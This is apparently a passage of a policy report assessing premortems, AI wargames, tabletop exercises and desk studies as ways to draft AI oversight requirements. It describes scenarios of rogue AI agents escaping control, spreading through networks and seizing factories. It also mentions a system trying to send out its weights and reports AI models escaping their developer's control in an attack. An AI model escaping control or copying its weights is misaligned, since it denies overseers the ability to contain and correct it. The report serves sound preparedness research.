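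Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Collins recounts that the students worked under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed, as a premortem requires, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

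Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident already. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, since the students may have improved the plan or may only have felt better because they had dealt with their own objections. For a team drafting oversight rules, a premortem looks like an easy way to lengthen the list of possible failures, but the team still needs another way to decide which failures need a rule.

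### Wargames with artificial players and umpires

Language models can play hundreds of games at little cost, which makes them an attractive substitute for human players if repeating an exercise makes its result more reliable. But their choices may not resemble those of the people they replace. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and could not meaningfully represent differences between opponents.

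Payne's own experiment had no human players. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model chose to withdraw or give the other side what it wanted, although some reduced the level of violence. Results depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. The sample is small, and newer models have since replaced all three players. Still, an analyst who had run only one version of the crisis could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more dangerous.

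The umpire can change the result too. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used an exercise with scripted player moves about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, kept the dice rolls the same, and varied only how the umpire set the odds for each of the 378 moves. Rerunning an AI umpire changed the outcome of 3 to 6% of the moves when it could only adjust odds taken from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the odds freely. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein measured whether the rulings were consistent, which is a lower standard than correctness.

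### From predicting events to writing requirements

None of these experiments asked anyone to write an oversight requirement. The exercise Epstein used comes closest, because its players could adopt a condition on the release of future AI agents. However, whether they did so depended partly on dice rolls, and the game did not test whether the condition would have prevented another attack.

Writing a requirement is in some ways harder than the tasks researchers have studied. Green's forecasters chose from a short list that always included something close to the right answer. People drafting a rule have to think of the options themselves and may overlook the one that matters. Green's role-players represented nurses, managers and governments, whose aims they could understand. It is much less clear how to brief someone to play an AI system whose abilities nobody has seen. An accurate forecast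 may still lead to an unworkable rule. Role-players might correctly predict that a company will resist a pause, but their prediction can't show whether any test could identify when the pause should begin.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could give several teams the documents that were available before a past incident and ask each team to draft five duties. Some teams would hold a tabletop exercise first, some would do a premortem, and the rest would go straight to drafting. Independent judges who did not know which method each team had used would then score every duty against what happened. The main difficulty would be finding participants who did not already know how the incident turned out.

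## Tabletop exercises about advanced AI

Organisations already run tabletop exercises about advanced AI, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says on its page that it has run hundreds. Only a few exercises have a public account detailed enough to show what the organisers told the players, what the players asked for, and whether any request became a rule.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

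Smith and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of such an exercise, a scenario called Robot Insurgency that RAND ran with four different groups over two months from spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The exercise takes 10 to 16 players, lasts two hours and needs no preparation. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of one post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world where politics and technology have otherwise changed little.

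In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is behind it. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why. The players decide what to do next and review their earlier advice. Some groups also worked backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or made it less severe, as RAND's players did in the nuclear exercises of the 1990s.

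Notetakers recorded what the players were trying to judge, which capabilities they lacked and which plans, or "playbooks", they wanted. RAND's analysts used the notes from all four runs to list seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

### What the players asked for

The players most wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be harmful. In every run, several players called for investment in tracing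 AI-enabled attacks quickly. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small real example of the problem, since five days passed between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's disclosure of its part.

The players also suggested measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can start on these before it can trace the attack.

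Tracing an AI agent would require rapid analysis of AI models, so the players wanted a team that could capture a copy of the agent, work out how dangerous it was, and find a way to counter it at short notice. They were unsure whether the government should build this team itself or borrow one from AI companies, where most of the expertise is. Either way, the team would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

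By the second turn, players in every run thought the agents might have damaged critical infrastructure beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a response plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They believed the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. Shutting machines down looked harder the more they discussed it. Many companies, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate, and some players thought each machine would need a physical off switch in case the attacker controlled its software.

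Players in a different exercise noticed the same gap. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company, with participants playing the CIA, the State Department and China, among others. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible. In both exercises the gap was the participants' impression, which an auditor could check by asking the agencies for their plans.

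Two of RAND's groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. A government would do better to settle that question before a crisis.

How often an idea came up is a poor guide to its importance. In the second turn, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society, but players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed for it. A response plan that missed this could have failed as soon as coordination began. When Green used role play to forecast decisions, the most common outcome across several groups was usually the right one. Repeating an exercise that looks for gaps has a different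 purpose, since the most useful idea may come from a single group.

The players asked mostly for things that a national security council could use. None of the twelve capabilities and playbooks would require an AI company to test or monitor its own models, although such a requirement might have stopped the agents from getting loose. This omission follows from RAND's purpose. Smith and colleagues designed the exercises to improve the response to crises because they expect US policy on advanced AI to develop more through crises than through rules made beforehand. A group that played a company's safety board a month before the attack would probably have produced a very different list.

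### How much came from the script

The exercise's design also partly explains the finding about attribution. RAND's script withheld the attacker's identity and made that uncertainty one of the first turn's decisions, so the players were likely to ask who was responsible. The scenario also had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, and every group then asked for better ways to shut systems down. The players supplied the reasoning themselves, particularly the point that the responses to different attackers are mutually exclusive.

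All four groups agreed that attributing the attack mattered, but they worked from nearly the same script, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between four separately designed exercises would be. The later runs RAND plans would be more informative, because players in some of them may start with a quick way to trace the attack or with better-protected infrastructure. If their advice hardly changes, the capability that earlier groups wanted was probably of little use in this crisis.

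RAND chose both the crisis and the players. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. To find officials, RAND began with offices that worked on AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties and people recommended by invitees and its own experts. Such players can follow a technical briefing, but many of them probably already believed that AI could cause this kind of crisis.

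The influence of design is easier to see in Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, because its designers describe it frankly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team devises up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. The game is closer to a wargame, though its designers call it a tabletop exercise.

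Teams that played companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most advanced AI the choice of waiting because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew the safety arguments well. In some games, players paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. Teams also stole one another's model weights and research secrets so often that many players discovered late in the game that they had lost their lead.

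Other results follow closely from the rules. Governments in the game usually reacted late, and their policies seldom kept up with the companies. But the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than they had thought. Players usually failed to overcome this built-in handicap, which is weak evidence about how real governments will behave.

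The refusals to wait are somewhat better evidence, because the rules allowed either choice. But the game sets victory conditions for each team, and a player trying to win has much less to fear from a disaster than a real executive does. The frequent thefts are harder to interpret. They support investing early in security, which Karnofsky recommended on other grounds, but the game also encourages theft by giving every team a cyber score and the option of acting in secret.

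Facilitators filled in a form about the main events after only 17 of the 43 games. For the article, the three lead facilitators each listed lessons with the help of those forms, then sorted the lessons into groups in a session led by a fourth author. The three had designed the game, umpired it and written about it, and had compared experiences over the years. They acknowledge all of this and warn that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

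Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams playing China's government took AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the US government. But most players lived in Europe or North America, and players were often less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans had difficulty switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The finding may therefore reflect how Western players imagine Chinese officials more than it reflects the officials themselves.

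Designers can also leave out an actor that turns out to matter. The company roles in Intelligence Rising went to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that by 2024, smaller companies were producing many of the most innovative AI systems. A rule based on the game might have covered only the large firms.

The organisers have replied to some of these objections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they designed Intelligence Rising mainly to teach, and that they want other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the lessons. Girven, one of RAND's organisers, writes that the goal of its exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and that each run adds data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. Girven's reply is a fair answer to the objection that a scenario is unlikely, but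 it is less helpful against the complaint about scripts, because a government with limited money still has to choose which crises to prepare for.

The variety of RAND's scenarios is a stronger reply. RAND has published reports on others, beginning with *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), and plans to look for needs that recur across them. A need that arises in very different crises depends less on any single script. For example, the proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include monitoring proliferation, improving early warning of biological threats, and strengthening intelligence. The Robot Insurgency players also asked for ways to find out quickly what was going on, but almost any crisis would produce a request that general.

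### From a wish to a rule

Few of these requests are specific enough for anyone to judge later whether they were met. "Rapid" analysis could take an hour or a month, and unless someone specific is required to provide it, no one can be held responsible if it never arrives. The table rewrites four of the Robot Insurgency players' requests as duties that an auditor could check. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

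| What the players wanted | A duty that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Quick attribution | Within 72 hours of a major attack, the national cybersecurity agency must report which suspects it has ruled out, and why |
| Rapid AI analysis | Three AI companies must keep staff on call who can start examining a captured model within a day |
| Resilient infrastructure | Once a year, every large water company must run its pumps for 48 hours without its computer network |
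| A response plan | The government must keep a list of who can shut down each type of networked robot, and test the contacts every six months |

Duties written this way can fail. The water companies might find that their pumps can't run without the network, and the rule would then be unworkable until they had rebuilt the pumps. RAND presents its list as areas for research and investment, so the lack of detail is not a mistake. But someone else has to draft the duties before the exercises can provide evidence for or against foresight.

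Some organisers use exercises to help them write scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises that informed AI 2027, its detailed story of how AI might develop, and also took feedback from more than 100 people. The writers worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending. Exercises can help writers see how people in different roles might react, but the result is another scenario, and somebody would still have to derive duties from it.

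Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary, but recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios. This recommendation does not specify what officials should require.

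The clearest example of an exercise leading to an official document comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US computer networks. On 13 June 2024 it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA had them work through how their organisations would share information and respond together, a much more modest task than stopping rogue agents from seizing factories. Clayton Romans, a CISA official quoted by CyberScoop, said that part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary with companies new to the field.

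CISA already had the idea for an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and the government should work together after an incident, and held the first exercise to help write it. When CISA released the playbook after a second exercise, it said the two sessions had "helped refine" it. That could mean small corrections or new procedures, so it is unclear from this phrase which parts came from the players. The playbook is also only guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow. Even in this case, the clearest one, the public evidence does not show that an exercise led to any particular duty.

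In the blog post *Thoughts*, one participant in the first exercise praised CISA for running it well but argued that it started from too broad a question, because "information sharing" covers too many different situations. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and data, and a large group of companies may include a firm's customers, suppliers and competitors. A company might know whom to tell about an incident but stay silent because it had more to lose than to gain. The participant wanted organisers to ask first what each party lacked and what would make it worthwhile for others to provide it.

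The same participant doubted that AI incidents were very different from ordinary cyber incidents, and suspected that existing procedures could adapt. They also urged security teams to assume that an intruder will get in, and to focus on detecting, containing and recovering from the intrusion faster. This advice could lead to required time limits that are easy to test. Testers can stage a harmless intrusion without warning, measure how long staff take to notice it, and compare that time with the limit.

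None of the other exercises has yet led to a duty that was in force when a real case arose, though the work that followed each could influence a rule one day. RAND plans further runs, and the Institute for Security and Technology is using its results in research on loss of control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend binding international agreements with technical checks, and suggest that governments assess nationalisation early so that they never have to attempt it in a hurry.

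### Rehearsing the political aftermath

AI companies also hold exercises, sometimes with a different aim. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They expect the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, but would face an economy that depends on AI investment and many models that anyone can already download. OpenAI told Axios, which published the story, that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

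The imagined event is close to the one in Robot Insurgency, but rehearsing the political fallout takes different information from setting monitoring requirements. To prepare for the fallout, a company needs to know who will get the blame, what Congress is likely to propose and which politicians to brief. To set monitoring requirements, it needs to know how soon its staff would notice an agent leaving a test machine, and who has the authority to cut the connection at night. A company could prepare very well for the fallout without learning anything about the monitoring it needs. OpenAI's description is broad enough to include both, but the planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

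These rehearsals could still affect oversight. According to Curi, the executives believe that regulation cannot pass for now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. One proposal with support from both parties and some of the industry would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. RAND's players had asked for shutdown switches on robots and other machines a year earlier, but they may not have influenced the proposal, since the idea is obvious.

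Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, lawmakers will be in a hurry and will probably use whatever drafts are ready. A company that had prepared a draft could have more influence on the rules than any exercise that ended in a wish list, and it would be helping to write rules that apply to itself.

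## Desk studies that test existing rules against imagined AI systems

A scenario walkthrough checks the rules already in force, whereas tabletop exercises mostly produce wish lists. A walkthrough is inexpensive because an analyst needs only a scenario and the relevant documents, and anyone who doubts a finding can check the same documents.

### Fifteen imagined uses at five universities

Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested five universities in Western Australia this way, using 133 public documents on matters such as assessment, privacy, research ethics and appeals. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before scoring anything, which made it harder to adjust them later to get a neater result.

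The 15 scenarios cover five activities, each at three levels of autonomy: coursework, representing a student, group work, research, and keeping a lasting memory of a student. In *augmentation*, a person stays in control and the AI system helps, for example with drafting an essay. In *delegation*, a person sets the goal, hands over a limited task and reviews the result. In *autonomous substitution*, the system has standing authority or acts across several settings with little review, for example by completing a student's coursework for a whole semester. Because the activity stays the same across levels, the analyst can see at which level the rules fail.

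Poudyal scored six links from 0 to 3 for every university and scenario. The table covers each link for one of the hardest scenarios, in which an AI system represents a student in an appeal. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Link | Question | The appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do the documents cover this actor, action and setting? | Students may bring a support person, but no rule settles whether software counts |
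| Authority | Does a named person or body have the power to decide, with criteria and a route for review? | A committee runs appeals but has no criteria for admitting an AI representative |
| Coherence | Are the rules compatible with each other? | The privacy and appeals rules do not conflict |
| Procedure | Can the person affected follow an ordered set of steps? | The student can lodge an appeal but has no way to request an AI representative |
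| Safeguards | Do the rules protect the rights at stake? | No rule settles whether the system's concessions bind the student |
| Adaptation | Can the university notice changes and revise its rules? | The policy comes up for review every three years, whatever happens |

Poudyal does not average the scores, because a clear statement of principle does not help a student if nobody has the power to decide. A case counts as *indeterminate* if the documents do not cover it, assign no more than generic responsibility for it, provide no procedure, or lack a critical safeguard. In the invented appeal, the committee's lack of criteria would be enough on its own. A case counts as *resolved* only if specific rules settle it. The middle category, *structured discretion*, covers cases in which a named authority decides under stated criteria and the student can ask for a review.

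| Level | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| All 75 cases | 6 | 14 | 55 |

The universities had a complete route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases at the lowest level of autonomy, 4 of 25 at the middle level and none at the highest. The real appeal scenario failed at all five universities.

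Coursework was an exception to the decline. Only two universities had a complete route when AI helped with drafting, but four had one when AI produced the work, probably because a rule against machine-written assignments is easier to write than a rule about how much help is too much. Those four were the only governed cases of delegation in the study. Greater autonomy seems to make rules fail when the system starts doing something their drafters never imagined, such as attending a class in a student's place, but it can make the rules clearer when it turns a grey area into plain misconduct.

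The universities' documents named a responsible role in all 75 cases. But in 50 of them they named it only generically, without enough criteria or process for the person in that role to reach a decision that others could review. A student who reads "consult your lecturer" learns whom to ask, but not how the lecturer will decide or how to challenge the answer. Appointing another AI officer would not fix this. Poudyal recommends connecting existing roles to criteria, a procedure and a route for review.

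One person wrote the scenarios, scored all 75 cases and audited the scores. Of the 55 indeterminate cases, five were near misses and the other 50 had an authority score of 1. In 30 of those 50, the authority score was the only outright failure. If a second coder had given those 30 cases a 2 for authority, none would have failed outright, though some might still have fallen short of a complete route. The 73% indeterminate rate therefore depends heavily on how one person distinguished a generic responsibility from a usable one.

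Poudyal also used only public documents. A university might handle an AI representative well because it has an internal manual or an experienced registrar who improvises. Poudyal describes the most autonomous scenarios as stress conditions, not forecasts, and did not test whether universities with more complete documents handle real cases better.

### Rating what a government could do

A university mostly has to decide whether to allow something, but in a national crisis somebody also has to find machines, cut connections or repair damage. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rate what a government is able to do. The first part of their method is a grid for choosing scenarios.

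The scenarios cover four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The three either-or questions differ by class. For loss of control, planners choose whether access to the dangerous ability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For biological attacks, they choose whether anyone intended the harm, whether the user had authority to use the ability for that purpose, and whether access is concentrated or widespread. Eight combinations per class make 32 possible scenarios. The paper gives the size of its library as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so at least three combinations must be empty.

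A government capability, in this method, is an action applied to a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For each capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government put it together during the crisis, without preparing?
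- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?

They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

Governments want different things from their preparations, so the last step is to apply a decision rule. In an invented example, the capability is cutting off the rented computers on which an escaped model is running. The raters judge it applicable and necessary but not deployable in time. They give it 3 for effectiveness and, because innocent customers would also lose service, 2 for side effects. The scenario has a severity of 2.

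| Decision rule | What the capability must have | Does the cut-off pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, in a scenario with a severity of 3 | No |

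Planners calculate the share of scenarios in which each capability passes, then prepare the capabilities with the highest shares. Cautious and bold governments can apply different rules to the same ratings.

In the pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities because they ran out of working hours. With 28 scenarios, those 13 capabilities made 364 pairs, and the full grid has 1,820. Each pair can need five ratings, ideally from several experts. The researchers did the rating themselves instead of recruiting a panel. They also tried using language models as raters, which would remove the bottleneck, but they accept that someone must first check such ratings against experts' judgement.

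Mengesha and colleagues found that governments would struggle most to improvise in loss-of-control crises. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could assemble on the spot was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could meet more of the need. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. This resembles Poudyal's rule about missing links, since an agency with the power to order a shutdown cannot carry it out if it cannot find the machines.

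However, no government has dealt with a crisis like these, so "necessary" was an informed guess. Raters who found loss of control especially frightening might mark almost everything as necessary, and the pilot had too few raters to rule this out. The method also does not determine when a government should start paying for a capability, so planners would still need a capability threshold or some other trigger.

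### Three emergencies in Washington

Wasil and colleagues used fewer scenarios and examined actual rules in more detail. One of their three scenarios is the case of a model that speeds up its own company's research. In the second, a company has built the same kind of model and stops work until it has adequate safeguards. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights because its tests suggest that the safeguards will hold. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around them, and the model makes biological weapons much easier to develop.

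Nobody can recall the weights once they are out, so working through the second and third emergencies shifts attention from response to prevention. For the second, Wasil and colleagues suggest keeping the most dangerous weights in data centres with no outside connection. For the third, they suggest the government could ban the release of such weights or require a safety case first.

Wasil and colleagues' most useful finding concerns President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of powerful models to report safety test results to the government. They pointed out that if an engineer noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary development, the company would have no duty to report it. The order also did not require companies to run safety tests. Even if a warning reached an official, they might not know whom to tell, and a superior might not see why a model that is good at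 AI research is a security problem. As at the universities, people held the responsible posts but had no clear procedure for acting on a warning.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and with it the reporting duty that Wasil and colleagues wanted to strengthen, so their walkthrough was out of date on one of its central points within six months. Other lawmakers have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the incident-reporting article of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

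Some parts of the imagined world have held up better than others. Wasil and colleagues supposed that chatbots and AI agents would have more than 500 million active users. By late 2025, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The same report describes China as the leader in models whose weights anyone can download. This weakens the remedy for the third emergency, because a US rule on publishing weights would not bind a developer in China.

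Mengesha and colleagues criticize such work for examining one class of threat in depth and neglecting the rest. That is a little harsh on a paper that covers runaway research, theft and biological weapons. But its first two emergency scenarios involve the same model, and a selection of only three hand-picked scenarios could easily reflect the authors' own preoccupations.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

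The US National Planning Scenarios are the best-documented case of a lopsided set of scenarios. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how they were chosen. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The White House's Homeland Security Council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders already had well-tested ways to handle such events. The *National Planning Scenarios* itself lists nuclear plant accidents among its omissions.

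Some state and local officials objected that the set of scenarios did not reflect the actual risks. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had wanted the smallest set that would require the full range of responses, and had never meant the scenarios as a ranking.

This reply is stronger than one would expect from the count of 12 in 15. The department derived more than 1,600 tasks from the scenarios, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36 were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism, since rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way whatever caused the collapse. Mengesha and colleagues write that the scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism, but the skew did little harm to most of the list.

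In disaster planning, the bias in the scenarios was strongest in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism. This matters for AI because most oversight requirements are meant to prevent something. Police can use the same radios after a bomb or a flood, but a test for biological knowledge will not show whether a model can copy itself. A biased set of scenarios could therefore distort AI rules more than it distorted disaster planning.

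Most of the department's grants to first responders were also for dealing with terrorism, and state and local officials told GAO that the emphasis on terrorism was too heavy. The scenarios probably did not cause this emphasis, because Congress and the president had asked for it after the attacks of September 2001, and the same fear of terrorism shaped the scenarios.

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) recalled soon afterwards that two presidential directives had told the department in 2003 to prepare for all hazards. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, yet the storm overwhelmed state and local responders almost immediately, and GAO later concluded that even the combined resources of federal, state and local governments and private organisations had not been enough. The planners had identified the need but had not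 yet met it, which is closest to "right but not acted on". However, the department had published its interim preparedness goal only in March 2005 and did not expect the supporting programmes to be fully running until October 2008. A law of October 2006, now in the U.S. Code, provides for planning scenarios that reflect the relative risk of all hazards, including natural disasters.

### Britain's five futures

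The British government's AI scenarios describe whole societies in 2030, and each department works out what would go wrong in its own area. The first version was *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the Government Office for Science. The office chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how safe it would be, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

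The June 2026 version uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress is also slow in *Open Frontier*, but almost anyone, including criminals, can get powerful models. In *Augmented Growth*, AI matches most people at most mental tasks and humans stay involved in the work, whereas in *Transformation Economy* it replaces many workers. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and some systems secretly resist control.

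The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and assumes that the UK government does nothing in response. Assuming no response keeps the scenarios neutral, so a department can add its own policy and see how it performs. The set also includes futures in which AI causes less trouble than expected, which is useful because planners who look only at crises will rarely find rules that turn out to be unneeded. The grid used by Mengesha and colleagues is easier for outsiders to check than a vote among experts, because a vote leaves less of a record.

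Departments can easily lose this advantage. The Department of Health and Social Care tested its strategies against only three of the five futures, leaving out both in which progress slows. It reasoned that the health service should ask how to use advanced AI rather than whether it will exist. This made the exercise more focused, but the department could no longer use it to find out which plans would waste money if progress slowed.

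Mengesha and colleagues compared their crises with the five British futures and found that every crisis could happen in at least two of them. They conclude that a government cannot dismiss the capabilities these crises call for as irrelevant to the futures it already considers possible. That is true, but most of the crises could not happen in *Slow Burn*, and the futures are listed without likelihoods, so we cannot tell from the list how much weight to give that one. If *Slow Burn* happens, the government will have paid for many capabilities it did not need.

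Whole-society scenarios can also tie a danger to the wrong date. In *Take-Off*, a leaked memo suggests that a system tried to send its weights to an outside server, but the scenario's most advanced systems appear only from 2029. A month after the report came out, OpenAI's models escaped their developer's control in the attack on Hugging Face. They did not copy themselves, but they escaped without any of the superhuman abilities that *Take-Off* describes. The Government Office for Science had warned in its key findings that AI could operate outside human control even without dramatic advances, but an official who read only the five stories could have concluded that the problem was three years away.

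### How much a gap on paper proves

A desk study is most useful when its finding can be checked today. For example, a lawyer could determine in an afternoon whether Biden's order covered a discovery made outside a formal test, and nobody would first have to agree about the future of AI. A finding like this also suggests a specific fix, such as adding a sentence to the order.

But such a study can always find more gaps, because an inventive writer can think of a case that any given set of rules fails to cover. A long list of gaps may therefore reflect the writer's imagination more than any real danger. Choosing which gaps to close requires some idea of how likely each case is. In terms of the earlier formula, a walkthrough can improve q, the chance that a requirement fits the need, because it reveals duties that nobody has the authority to carry out. It provides no evidence about p, the chance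 that the capability arrives, so finding fifty-five indeterminate cases does not show how likely a student is to send an AI system to an appeal.

An organisation's documents can also make it look more capable than it is. A desk study of US disaster planning in the summer of 2005 would have found a major hurricane among the scenarios and a list of the capabilities needed to deal with one, but it would not have shown how quickly Katrina would overwhelm the people who were supposed to use those plans.

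To measure how serious this problem is, researchers could collect the policies universities had in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, score them with Poudyal's method, and then look at how each university handled its first cases of AI-written coursework. If universities with fewer gaps in their policies reached faster and fairer decisions, such gaps would be a useful warning. If there was no difference, the gaps would mostly be a reason to tidy the documents. Poudyal suggests a similar check for future work, comparing the documents with incident reviews and with how staff handle real cases.

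## Reactors, banks, epidemics and genetic engineering: requirements compared with events

Regulators of older technologies imagined reactor accidents, housing slumps, pandemics and escaped bacteria, and wrote requirements for them. Most of those events have since happened, and the rest have had decades to happen, so we can compare the requirements with records of what people did later and apply the five verdicts, from "right" to "unworkable".

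### Nuclear reactors

When the US Atomic Energy Commission began to license commercial reactors, it asked what was the worst accident that engineers could reasonably think possible, and called this the *maximum credible accident*. For the water-cooled reactors that American utilities bought, this was usually a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Regulators later preferred the term *design-basis accident*, meaning one that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, but the rules still centred on the pipe break. Planning for this break led regulators to require emergency pumps to flood the core and a containment building strong enough to hold the steam and radioactivity.

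A plant that can survive one very large accident is not necessarily safe in a smaller one. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the government, tried to cover accidents more evenly by diagramming what could follow from each initial fault and estimating the chance of each branch. It concluded that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error added more to the risk of a melted core than a large pipe break did. Outside reviewers thought the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

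Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

The containment requirement was therefore right, even though it was written with a different accident in mind, because a thick building works whatever caused the core to melt. Rasmussen's team was also right to point to the danger of small leaks in 1975, and a valve stuck in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

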